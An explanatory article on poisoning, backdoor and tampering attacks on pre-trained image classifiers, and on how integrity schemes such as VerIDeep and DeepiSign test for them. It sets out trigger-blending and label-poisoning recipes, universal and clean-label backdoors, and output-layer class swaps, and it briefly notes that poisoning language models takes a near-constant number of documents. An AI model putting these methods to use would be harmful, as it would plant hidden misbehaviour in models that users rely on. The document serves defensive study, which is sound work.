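# Poisoning, Tampering and Fine-Tuning Attacks on Pre-Trained Image Classifiers

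## Image classifiers, released models and the places where they can be altered

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "Stop" or "Speed limit 80" for a photograph of a road sign. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A network's output depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using labelled example images. ResNet18, a common and fairly small network, has about 11 million weights. Many users lack the data and computing time for training, so they download a pre-trained model, a network that someone else has trained and released.

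Anyone who can access a model's training images, its weights or the machine that runs it can change its answers. Poisoning usually means corrupting the training data, and tampering means altering the finished model. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, and it may be innocent or hostile. Researchers do all three to their own models to test integrity schemes, which check that a deployed model is still the one its owner approved.

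### From pixels to a class

Mathematically, a classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image $x$, a long list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. The symbol $\theta$ stands for everything the network has learned: the weights proper, which multiply their inputs, and the biases, which shift the result. (The word "weights" often covers both.) Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), whose paper *BadNets* introduced one of the best-known attacks on image classifiers, write the work of a single layer as

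$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer (or the pixels, for the first layer), $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the layer's weights and biases, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, many layers slide small grids of weights called filters across the image. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the image's features.

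The output layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class. Each class has its own row of weights and its own bias there, which makes this layer a convenient target. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 4 for "Stop", 2 for "Speed limit 80" and 1 for "Yield" into probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. It preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

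Training looks for weights that make the predictions agree with the labels. Given $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a loss function $L$ that grows as a prediction moves away from its label, the aim is

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

For a large network, training software minimizes the loss only approximately. It takes a small batch of images, calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each weight, and adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Poisoning exploits the fact that this procedure fits whatever pairs of image and label it receives, whether or not the labels are true.

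### One traffic-sign classifier, from training data to service

Gu and colleagues built a classifier from 8,612 photographs of U.S. traffic signs in three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. In their scenario, a developer trains a network on these images, measures its accuracy and uploads the weight file to a public repository. A user who needs to recognise five classes of Swedish signs downloads the file and widens the output layer from three outputs to five. The user leaves the convolutional layers unchanged and retrains the remaining layers on Swedish images. Reusing a network for a related task in this way is called transfer learning. Fine-tuning in the narrower sense continues training from the existing weights, usually briefly and at a small learning rate.

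The finished model then goes into service, perhaps in the cloud. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), a paper on checking cloud models from outside, describes this arrangement. The customer uploads the model, and the provider stores it and opens an interface. End users send in images, and the provider's software prepares each one, runs the network and returns an answer. After the upload, the customer cannot reliably inspect the file in use and can only send images and look at the answers.

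A model on a phone or in a car runs on hardware that its developer no longer controls. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on such models, cites DeepPayload, which adds a backdoor to an already compiled and deployed model without training data or retraining. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

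An attacker can enter this history at five points.

| Where the attack enters | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Pictures in the training set, often with their labels | A way to add or modify some of the training data; no access to the model |
| Class labels and output layer | Labels before training, or the last layer afterwards | Control over labelling, or write access to the model |
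| Weight file | Chosen weights, by direct editing or by retraining selected parts | Write access in transit, in storage or on the device |
| Memory | Single bits of the weights while the model runs | A way to disturb the machine's memory; the stored file can stay intact |
| Further training | Usually many weights, each by a little | A copy of the model, some images, and a way to put the result in the original's place |

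*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has a more general list of six attacker capabilities: control over training data, the model, test images and source code, the ability to query the model, and the ability to set the labels. Backdoors planted through training data are unusual in requiring control over both training data and test images, because someone has to plant the trigger during training and someone has to show it to the finished model later.

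The taxonomy lists model poisoning, meaning direct changes to a model's parameters, as a training-stage attack. Papers on integrity schemes mostly assume that the attacker alters the model after training. He and colleagues consider tampering on the way to the cloud or in cloud storage, and a dishonest provider who swaps in a cheaper model. *DeepiSign-G* (Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can do nearly anything, including retrain the model and edit any weight. This assumption is generous to attackers but sensible for testing a detector, because the test measures whether the detector catches a change, regardless of how likely the break-in was.

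### What the usual figures measure

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, is the obvious acceptance test. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a user who has outsourced training holds back a validation set $D$ and accepts the returned weights $\theta'$ only if the accuracy $A(f_{\theta'}, D)$ reaches a threshold $a^*$.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that receive the result the attacker wanted. That result may be one particular class or any wrong class, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which. Some papers instead report measures for which lower values indicate a more successful attack. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues compute error against the attacker's labels, so a low error on triggered images means that the attack worked. In their traffic-sign experiment with randomly chosen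 wrong labels, they report accuracy against the true class, so a low accuracy means that the attack worked.

Per-class error is the share of test images from one true class that the model assigns to another class, such as the share of stop signs it labels as something else. Bit error rate is the share of watermark bits that the checker reads back wrongly, and it doesn't depend on the model's predictions. It applies to models that carry a fragile watermark, which is hidden data that any change to the model should damage. An untouched model gives 0%, while a fully scrambled watermark gives about 50%, since a random bit matches the original half the time. The rate doesn't measure how dangerous a change is, because a harmless change can produce a high rate and a dangerous one a low rate.

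Clean accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model is intact. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 signs, of which 20 are stop signs, an attacker could retrain the model to read every stop sign as a speed limit and lower its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. If the extra training also slightly improved the model on other signs, that gain could offset some or all of the loss.

| True class | Images | Original: Stop | Original: Speed limit | Original: Other | Altered: Stop | Altered: Speed limit | Altered: Other |
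|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 180 | 0 | 172 | 8 | 0 | 177 | 3 |
| Other | 800 | 2 | 13 | 785 | 0 | 1 | 799 |

Both models classify 977 images correctly, a clean accuracy of 97.7%, but the error on stop signs has risen from 0% to 95%. The numbers were chosen to make the two accuracies equal, but in general, ruining only a class that makes up a share $s$ of the test images can lower clean accuracy by at most $s$. With 40 equally common signs, this limit is 2.5 percentage points, which a buyer could easily attribute to ordinary variation between training runs.

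Per-class figures would expose this attack but not a well-made backdoor, because the test set contains no triggers and every row of the table could look normal. Gu and colleagues note that validation cannot reveal the attack on their own digit classifiers because the validation images are all clean. Measuring accuracy does reveal clumsy damage. He and colleagues leave out of their tests any attack that degrades every class, because a few ordinary images are enough to reveal it.

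### Which attacks three integrity papers used

Researchers have turned these possibilities into test cases in three papers on integrity schemes. *VerIDeep* checks a model by sending it sensitive samples, which are images built so that the model's output changes when its weights change slightly. *DeepiSign* (Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal, 2021) and the later *DeepiSign-G* use fragile watermarks. The table groups the papers' attacks by what happens to the model and gives the papers' own names for them in quotation marks.

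| Kind of change | He and colleagues, *VerIDeep* | Abuadbba and colleagues, *DeepiSign* | Abuadbba and colleagues, *DeepiSign-G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a trigger | "Neural network trojan attack": retraining around selected neurons of a face classifier | "Targeted input poisoning": retraining with a marked, mislabelled image | "Face recognition trojaning"; also "text sentiment trojaning", on a model that reads film reviews |
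| Errors on chosen classes, no trigger | "Targeted poisoning": retraining so that the model misreads stop signs | "Output poisoning": exchanging two classes in the output layer | "Output poisoning": retraining on swapped labels; "direct targeted tampering": setting the 512 output weights for "Stop" to zero |
| Further training with no chosen error | None | "Fine-tuning": training at ten times the original learning rate | None |
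| Compression | "Model compression": storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 | None | None |
| Random noise on some weights | "Arbitrary weights modification": 0.1% to 80% of the weights of a one-layer network | None | "Arbitrary tampering": 0.00001% to 1% of the weights of two deep networks |

The attack names don't reliably indicate what the experimenters did. "Output poisoning" is the clearest example. In *DeepiSign*, it means swapping "deer" and "dog" in the output layer while leaving every hidden layer unchanged. In *DeepiSign-G*, it means swapping the labels of "Stop" and "Speed limit 80" in the training data and then retraining, which normally changes weights throughout the network. Both papers cite the same 2018 work on watermarking for the term, and *DeepiSign-G* also describes its version as data poisoning. A check that covered only the hidden layers would probably detect the retraining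 but could miss the class swap in the output layer.

The term "targeted" is also used inconsistently. He and colleagues use it for errors on a whole class, without a trigger. The "targeted input poisoning" in *DeepiSign* does use a trigger, so it is backdoor poisoning in the terminology of Vassilev and colleagues, who reserve "targeted" for attacks on a small number of chosen samples. *DeepiSign* also treats fine-tuning as a separate attack, whereas *VerIDeep* treats it as the technique used for targeted poisoning.

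Two papers can run nominally the same test at very different scales. The smallest noise test in *DeepiSign-G* changes 0.00001% of the weights, which in ResNet18 is about one weight out of 11 million. The smallest in *VerIDeep* changes one weight in a thousand, in a single-layer network. Comparing the two schemes' detection rates under the heading "arbitrary changes" would therefore be of very little use.

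None of the three papers tests bit flips in memory. The same kinds of alteration recur in later work. For example, *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) reports tests against backdoors, fine-tuning at a small learning rate, pruning (the removal of weights) and 8-bit storage.

### The difference from adversarial examples

A better-known way to fool a classifier leaves the model alone. An adversarial example is a test image with a small, carefully computed change $\delta$ that makes an honest network answer wrongly:

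$$f_\theta(x+\delta) \neq f_\theta(x)$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same on both sides. With a backdoor the weights have become $\theta'$, and the comparison is between two models. On an ordinary image they ideally agree, $f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x)$, while on an image with the trigger $\Delta$ they part ways:

$$f_{\theta'}(x+\Delta) \neq f_\theta(x+\Delta)$$

Real backdoored models also differ from the original on a few clean images. Backdoor attacks and adversarial examples can look identical from the roadside, since either may involve a sticker on a stop sign. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model. The attacker has to find a pattern that happens to fool the existing network. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it, so the pattern can be as simple as a plain yellow sticky note.

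An owner who still has a trusted copy of the model can often tell whether the image or the system is at fault by running the suspicious image through both the copy and the deployed model. If both make the same mistake, the problem is probably the image. If only the deployed model errs, someone has probably changed that model or another part of the system. An integrity scheme that raises no alarm over an adversarial example is working correctly, because the model is intact.

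The software around the network can blur this distinction. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites a study in which researchers injected code into the step that prepares images for the model. They compromised 81.56% of the 320 mobile apps they examined (about 261) without any knowledge of the models inside. The weights file in such an app would pass any check, even though the app gives users wrong answers.

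## Poisoned training images

An attacker who can add labeled images to the training set can teach a network an extra rule, such as "a yellow square means a speed limit". Such a rule is called a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. Most research on poisoned images concerns backdoors, although someone with access to the weight file can also create one without poisoned data. Other poisoning attacks need no trigger, and either cause an error on one chosen photograph or make the network less accurate overall.

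### The recipe

To put a trigger $\Delta$ into an image $x$, the attacker mixes the two pixel by pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. If $m$ is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere, the trigger covers that square and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. If $m$ is 0.2 everywhere, the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, and a pixel of brightness 200 under a black part of the pattern drops to 160. *PASTA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in newer image networks, uses the same formula with a single $m$ for the whole image. Some attacks instead add a weak pattern to the pixel values, $x' = x + \Delta$.

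The attacker then replaces the true label with a target class $t$, and the victim trains on clean and triggered images together:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta \left[\, \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{pN} L(f_\theta(x'_j), t) \right]$$

The first sum is the ordinary training objective. The second trains the network to output $t$ whenever the trigger is present, and the poisoned fraction $p$ sets the weight of this second sum.

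Papers define the poisoning rate $p$ in different ways. Gu and colleagues add triggered copies and keep the originals, so $p = 0.1$ means 10 triggered images for every 100 clean ones, or 9.1% of the mixed set. When poisoned images replace clean ones, $p$ is the poisoned share of the whole set. Some papers measure $p$ only within the target class. In a set with 100 equally large classes, poisoning 40% of one class poisons 0.4% of the whole set.

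### Why the network learns the trigger

Gu and colleagues' method may train a network on two copies of the same handwritten 7, one unaltered and labeled "7", the other with a bright pixel in the corner and labeled "3". The copies differ only in that pixel, so the network has to learn to use it to fit both labels.

A classifier with a single layer shows why the clean images hardly notice. Suppose that the corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image. Let $w_k$ be the weight that connects this pixel to the logit of class $k$. The loss on one image changes with that weight at the rate

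$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - y_k)\, x_{\text{corner}}$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. On every clean image the rate is zero, because $x_{\text{corner}}$ is zero. Only the poisoned images move this weight, and they can push it as high as they need. If the network gives a certain 7 a logit of 9 for "7" and 2 for "3", a corner pixel of value 1 with a weight of 8 towards "3" raises the second logit to 10 and changes the answer. Without the bright pixel, the same weight contributes nothing.

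A pixel is rarely black in every photograph, so the nearest equivalent is a pattern along which natural images vary little. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) consider the exact case, where clean images have no component along the poison's direction. They prove that a poisoned linear model then makes the same predictions on clean images as the clean model.

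Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study the case in which clean images do vary along that direction. They model two classes as clouds of normally distributed points, shift a fraction of one class by a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and give the shifted points the other label. For a squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the pull that the trained model feels along the trigger direction is approximately

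$$h(\alpha) = \frac{a\,\alpha}{b + c\,\alpha^2}$$

with positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ that depend on the data, the poisoned fraction and the training settings. The pull rises with the trigger's strength, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{b/c}$ and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned points so easy to classify that a small weight is enough to fit them, and a small weight does little when the attacker later shows the model a weaker trigger. Clean accuracy, meanwhile, goes up with $\alpha$, because the model spends less of its capacity on the poisons. The team saw both effects in a ResNet18 that had to tell two classes of photographs apart, with 5% of the training images poisoned. In the theory and in the experiment, triggers worked best along the directions in which natural images vary least.

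Direct evidence that a large network stores the trigger as a separate feature comes from Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer, unlike a convolutional network, cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. The team fed pairs of clean and triggered images to backdoored transformers and averaged the difference between the internal signals at a given layer. This gave one direction $r$ per model. Then they removed that direction from the weights:

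$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{T} W$$

Removing the direction reduced average attack success across 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.0%. Adding it to the signals of clean images caused 93.7% of them to be classified as the target class. One kind of trigger, a picture blended over the whole image, still worked after the removal on one data set. The method requires knowledge of the trigger, so it explains backdoors but is not a practical defence.

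The trigger is also usually easy to learn. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that models generally fit poisoned images more easily than clean ones, though some clean images are just as easy to fit.

### BadNets on digits and traffic signs

Flynn and colleagues credit *BadNets* with introducing trigger-based poisoning. In that paper, Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network that classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so that no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

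In the single-target attack, triggered copies of one digit were labeled as one other digit. The experiments covered all 90 such pairs, using the single-pixel trigger. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases fell by 0.05 points. Error on triggered digits, measured against the attacker's label, was at most 0.09%.

In the all-to-all attack, the network should classify a triggered 0 as 1, a triggered 1 as 2, and so on. This is harder because the network must recognize both the digit and the trigger and combine the two. The unmodified architecture also learned this task, giving the attacker's intended label for over 99% of triggered digits. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network trained only on clean images. Some filters in its first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

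Poisoning a larger fraction of the training images lowered the error on triggered digits and raised it on clean ones. The attack still worked when 10% of the training images had the trigger, a fraction that seemed small in 2017.

The traffic-sign experiment used the U.S. photographs described above and a network that locates a sign in a street scene and then classifies it. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The training data includes each sign's location, so the team could place the trigger on the sign and scale it to fit. They labeled the stop signs with triggers "speed limit".

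| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the average accuracies comparable, and a buyer who looked only at the average would probably have accepted all three networks. But the network backdoored with the bomb trigger lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, enough to make a careful buyer suspicious. Backdoors on harder images reduce accuracy on clean images more than those on MNIST do.

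In a second version of the attack, signs with the trigger received a random wrong label. The backdoored network then classified only 1.3% of signs with a yellow square correctly. A network without the backdoor classified 82.0% of the same pictures correctly, compared with 90.0% of clean ones, so the square itself accounts for about 8 points of the loss and the backdoor for the rest. The team also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph, which the backdoored network classified as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

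These networks had no first-layer filters dedicated to detecting the trigger, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles. But three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was in the image. The backdoor still had some effect after a user retrained the network for Swedish signs.

### Poisons with correct labels

Anyone who looks through a training set poisoned in this way can find stop signs labeled "speed limit". In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) add a weak signal to some images of the target class only, without changing the labels, so a marked 3 still has the correct label. At test time, they add the signal to other digits to try to make the network classify them as 3s.

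This is harder, because the network can already recognise the marked images by their content and gains little from using the signal. The share of marked images has to be large enough for the network to learn the signal, but not so large that it comes to depend on the signal and no longer recognises ordinary members of the class.

On MNIST, the signal was a ramp, a background that brightens gradually from left to right. The team marked 30% of one class, roughly 1,800 of the 60,000 training images, and repeated the attack for several target digits. When the same ramp was added to test images of other digits, the model classified 49% to 73% of them as the target, depending on the target digit. A ramp nearly three times as strong raised this to 87% to 92%. Clean accuracy stayed above 97%. The attack's success rate dropped quickly when fewer than 20% of the class's images were marked.

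A ramp is hard to detect in textured photographs, so the team used faint vertical waves for German traffic signs. The success rate ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and the strength of the waves. These figures are averages over the seven most easily fooled of fifteen classes, so they overstate the attack's success across all fifteen.

The waves have not aged well. In the tests of *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), they reached only 48.18% success with 10% of the target class marked. Yet the idea of leaving labels alone has become much stronger with a better pattern. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, look for the pattern $\delta$ that stands out most from natural variation, which means making $\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ as large as possible, where $\Sigma$ describes how pixels vary together in natural images.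 The quantity is large for patterns that natural images hardly ever contain, the same low-variance directions that Flynn and colleagues found. The attacker has no data from which to estimate $\Sigma$, but neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. With that assumption, the problem becomes

$$\max_{g}\;\; \lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2, \qquad -1 \le g_i \le 1$$

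with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ positive. Every term reaches its maximum at once if each pixel is $+1$ or $-1$ and each neighbour has the opposite sign, and that is a checkerboard.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, and changed each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. On a ResNet18, the success rate was 95.72% with 20 marked images, or 0.4% of the target class, and 74.41% with one. An unpoisoned network classified only 5.20% of the same test pictures as the target class, so the poison caused the response. Barni and colleagues' waves had a success rate of 0.36% with 20 images, but Barni and colleagues had already found that their method required marking a large share of the class.

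### Poisons without a trigger

A backdoor attacker has to alter the image at test time. An attacker can instead choose one test image in advance, leave it unaltered, and poison the training images so that the finished network misclassifies it.

*Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) names the 2018 work *Poison Frogs*, by Shafahi and colleagues, as an example that works through collisions in feature space. Let $g(x)$ be the features of an image $x$. The attacker slightly alters an ordinary image $x_p$ from the wrong class until

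$$g(x_p) \approx g(x_{\text{target}})$$

To a person, $x_p$ still matches its label. But the output layer receives only features, so training it to put $x_p$ in the labelled class puts the target image there too. Transfer learning suits this attack because retraining only the output layer, with the feature layers fixed, preserves the collision, whereas training the whole network can separate the two images' features again. Peinemann and colleagues cite an attack of this type on transfer learning that had a 100% success rate with a single poisoned image.

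Attacks need more poisoned samples when the model learns from scratch on captioned images. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacks CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and can then serve as a classifier. The success of its attack on single target images levelled off at 35 poisoned samples per target. Because the attack alters captions, this result indicates how many false captions it takes to mislead such a model, but is little evidence of how many images with altered pixels it would take.

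Accuracy-lowering poisons are older than either kind. Biggio and colleagues worked on them in 2012 for support vector machines, a simpler type of classifier, and Mei and Zhu wrote the problem in 2015 as one optimization inside another, according to *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*. The attacker looks for a set of poisons $P$ that makes the trained model as bad as possible on held-out images:

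$$\max_{P}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(D \cup P)\big), \qquad \theta^*(D \cup P) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, D \cup P)$$

The inner problem is a full training run, so solving it exactly would require retraining the network for every candidate set. Gu and colleagues cite a narrower attack that damages one class. In that work, Shen and colleagues studied a model that many users train jointly, and an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made the model misclassify the chosen class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues add that ordinary validation would reveal the damage, as it would if an attacker swapped the labels of two whole classes. Such attacks can ruin a model, but they are a poor way to get a buyer to accept a bad one.

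### How few poisoned images are enough

On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image can be enough. Researchers have mostly measured how many are needed at larger scale on ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most demanding test there is a universal backdoor, in which the attacker has a different trigger for each class and can make the classifier assign any picture to any class.

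Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, first gave each class its own random patch of coloured squares, but this failed almost completely with five poisoned images per class. They then based each patch on the features of its class. They used a separate, publicly available network to find the average features of each class, then recorded in a 30-bit code whether each of 30 combined features was above or below the average over all classes. The patch shows this code as black and white squares. Similar classes have similar codes, so an image that helps the network learn the trigger for one class also helps it learn the triggers for similar classes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, replaced the visible squares with faint noise and used a second network to coordinate the noise between related classes.

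| Poisoned images (share of ImageNet-1K) | Random patches, ResNet18 | Coded patches, ResNet18 | Faint noise, ResNet18 | Faint noise, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per class (0.16%) | 0.1% | 80.1% | 72.0% | 5.10% |
| 5 per class (0.39%) | 2.1% | 95.5% | 85.8% | 57.72% |
| 8 per class (0.62%) | 100% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 75.37% |

The first two columns of success rates come from Schneider and colleagues, and the other two come from Lin and colleagues. The noise barely changed clean accuracy, which was 69.72% with two poisons per class and 69.71% without any.

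The success rate of random patches jumps from near zero to 100% between five and eight poisoned images per class. Schneider and colleagues found that the network learned these patches only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to memorise individual training images. Stopping training earlier, a common precaution against overfitting, would therefore prevent the backdoor. The network learns coded patches gradually from the start, so stopping early enough to prevent them would also reduce accuracy on clean images. Adding classes makes the attack harder. With 12,000 poisoned images, coded patches succeeded 99.73% of the time on 2,000 classes but 47.31% on 6,000, where each class gets only two poisoned images.

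The low attack success rates in the transformer column may be due to how the attacks were designed and how the networks were trained, rather than to any resistance to poisoning. Lin and colleagues computed their noise with a convolutional network, and it transfers poorly to a different architecture. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard doesn't depend on any network, but with 20 marked images it reached a success rate of only 35.77% on a small transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. That transformer was also worse at the ordinary task, with a clean accuracy of 83.81% compared with 94.55% for the ResNet18, probably because transformers need more data. Transformers that have learned their ordinary task well seem to learn the trigger well too. When the team fine-tuned already trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded almost as often on the transformer Swin-T (79.21%) as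 on the convolutional ResNet-50 (82.13%).

Those 100-class results needed 520 marked images, which is only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. Few attackers could control that much of a class. Using slightly fewer images also made the attack much less reliable. On a ResNet18, its success rate fell from 83.76% with 520 images to 59.23% with 460.

Older triggers need more poisoned images in transformers as well. Karayalçin and colleagues found that, with 1% of the training images poisoned, attacks on some backdoored transformers from a public benchmark succeeded only 40% to 70% of the time.

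#### One poison against many clean images

Peinemann and colleagues show what a single poison has to overcome. Their linear classifier separates two classes with a weight vector $w$, and training minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ plus $C$ times a loss that vanishes once an image scores at least 1 on its own side. Suppose that the poison, a vector of length $r$, has not reached that score. Its own contribution to its score is then $Cr^2$. There are $n$ clean images, each of length at most $R$ and nearly at right angles to the poison, with a cosine of at most $\tau$. Together they can lower the score by at most $Cn\tau Rr$. The poison wins if

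$$r^2 - n\tau R\,r > \frac{1}{C}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

One poison can always be enough in principle, but for a given $\tau$ the strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean images. Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how strong a poisoned image can be. However, the bound is a worst case, and much weaker poisons reached 100% success in tests on real data, including CIFAR-10. Peinemann and colleagues did not examine whether a simple outlier filter would catch these poisons.

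For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In its tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. *ToxicTextCLIP* found something similar for captioned images, where success rose quickly once there were enough poisons and then levelled off. The ImageNet experiments can't show whether number or share matters for ordinary classifiers, because the larger data sets also had more classes.

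#### Images from the web

If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the data set, a huge data set gives little protection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, at about $60. That is about 40,000 images, twenty times as many as in the smallest attack in the table above. The $60 pays for control over the images but does not guarantee a working backdoor.

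Some backdoors arise without an attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports unintentional backdoors in web-crawled data that popular open models had already learned. It also reports that poisoned images tend to be outliers among their neighbours in feature space, and that standard outlier tests found nearly all of them in a data set of a few million images within 15 minutes on four graphics processors. Developers can defeat many of these attacks by filtering the data before training.

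#### Where the attack breaks down

All the attacks that *RPP* (2026) evaluates succeed much less often when the trigger is weak and few images are poisoned, although on a data set with extremely unequal classes, poisoning 0.3% of the images could be enough for a success rate over 95%. Regularization, a set of training techniques that discourage overfitting, usually lowers the success rate too. But in an evaluation summarised in *Isolate Trigger* (2025), it sometimes had no effect or even helped the attacker slightly, and results varied widely with the architecture and the trigger pattern.

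The attacker must also reproduce the trigger. A sticker in the street may appear at an angle, in bad light or partly dirty, and most of the attacks compared in *Lilith* (2026) weaken when the trigger at test time differs from the one in training. *Lilith*'s own attack uses one trigger in training and a family of variants at test time. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, unseen variants succeeded at least 90% of the time in all 25 combinations of data set and architecture, and clean accuracy fell by up to 3.4 percentage points.

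### The poisoning test in *DeepiSign*

The "targeted input poisoning" that Abuadbba and colleagues use in *DeepiSign* is a simple version of the BadNets attack. They start with a trained network that already carries their watermark. They add a mark that resembles a red sticky note to a random MNIST image of a "0", relabel it "3", and return it to the training set. For CIFAR-10, they mark an image of a deer and relabel it "dog". They then retrain the network on the poisoned set with the original training settings. They do much the same with ImageNet.

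Their definition of the attack requires at least one such image, but it isn't clear how many they used. They state that accuracy did not suffer. Their results table gives bit error rates for the watermark but no attack success rates, so a reader can't tell how often a marked zero was classified as a three. One image might have been enough, as it often was for the checkerboard, or it might have had no effect, as with the random patches on ImageNet with two images per class.

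This matters less for testing a watermark than for testing an attack, because retraining changes weights throughout the network whether or not the backdoor takes hold. Retraining on clean images alone would also have changed them. The experiment therefore tests whether *DeepiSign* detects retraining, and the marked deer images may have had very little effect on the result.

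## Tampering with outputs

A backdoored classifier misclassifies only images that contain the trigger. An attacker can instead make a classifier misclassify ordinary images of a whole class, for example so that it labels every stop sign as a speed limit sign. *DeepiSign* uses the term "output poisoning" for exchanging classes, and *DeepiSign-G* uses it for retraining on swapped labels. Both cite a 2018 watermarking paper for the term, but that paper is about owners who train a backdoor into their own model so that they can later prove it is theirs.

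Four different acts can make a classifier give wrong answers without a trigger.

| Act | What the attacker changes | Answer to a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging two classes | Two class names, or two rows of the output layer | The other class of the pair |
| Retraining on swapped labels | Normally weights in every layer | Almost always the other class of the pair |
| Disabling one class | The weights that feed one output | Usually the class that used to come second |
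| Changing the result at run time | A label file, program code or a passing value in memory; no weights | Depends on the change |

### Exchanging two classes

The output layer computes the logits $z$ from an image's features $h$:

$$z = Wh + b$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per class, and $b$ has one bias per class. Suppose a network has the classes "Stop", "Speed limit 80" and "Yield", in that order, and an attacker swaps the first two rows of $W$ and the first two biases. The first two logits are then swapped, but the program still reads the first one as the score for "Stop".

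| Image | Logits before | Answer before | Logits after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4, 2, 1 | Stop | 2, 4, 1 | Speed limit 80 |
| 80 km/h sign | 1, 5, 0 | Speed limit 80 | 5, 1, 0 | Stop |
| Yield sign | 1, 0, 6 | Yield | 0, 1, 6 | Yield |

The exchange leaves the features unchanged and only reorders the three scores for each image. The softmax probability of the top class therefore stays the same, at 84.4% for this stop sign.

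Swapping the two names in the program's list of classes has the same effect without changing any weights. The logits for the stop sign are still 4, 2 and 1, but the program now labels the first "Speed limit 80". If an attacker swapped both the rows and the names, the program would give the same answers as before, even though the weight file had changed.

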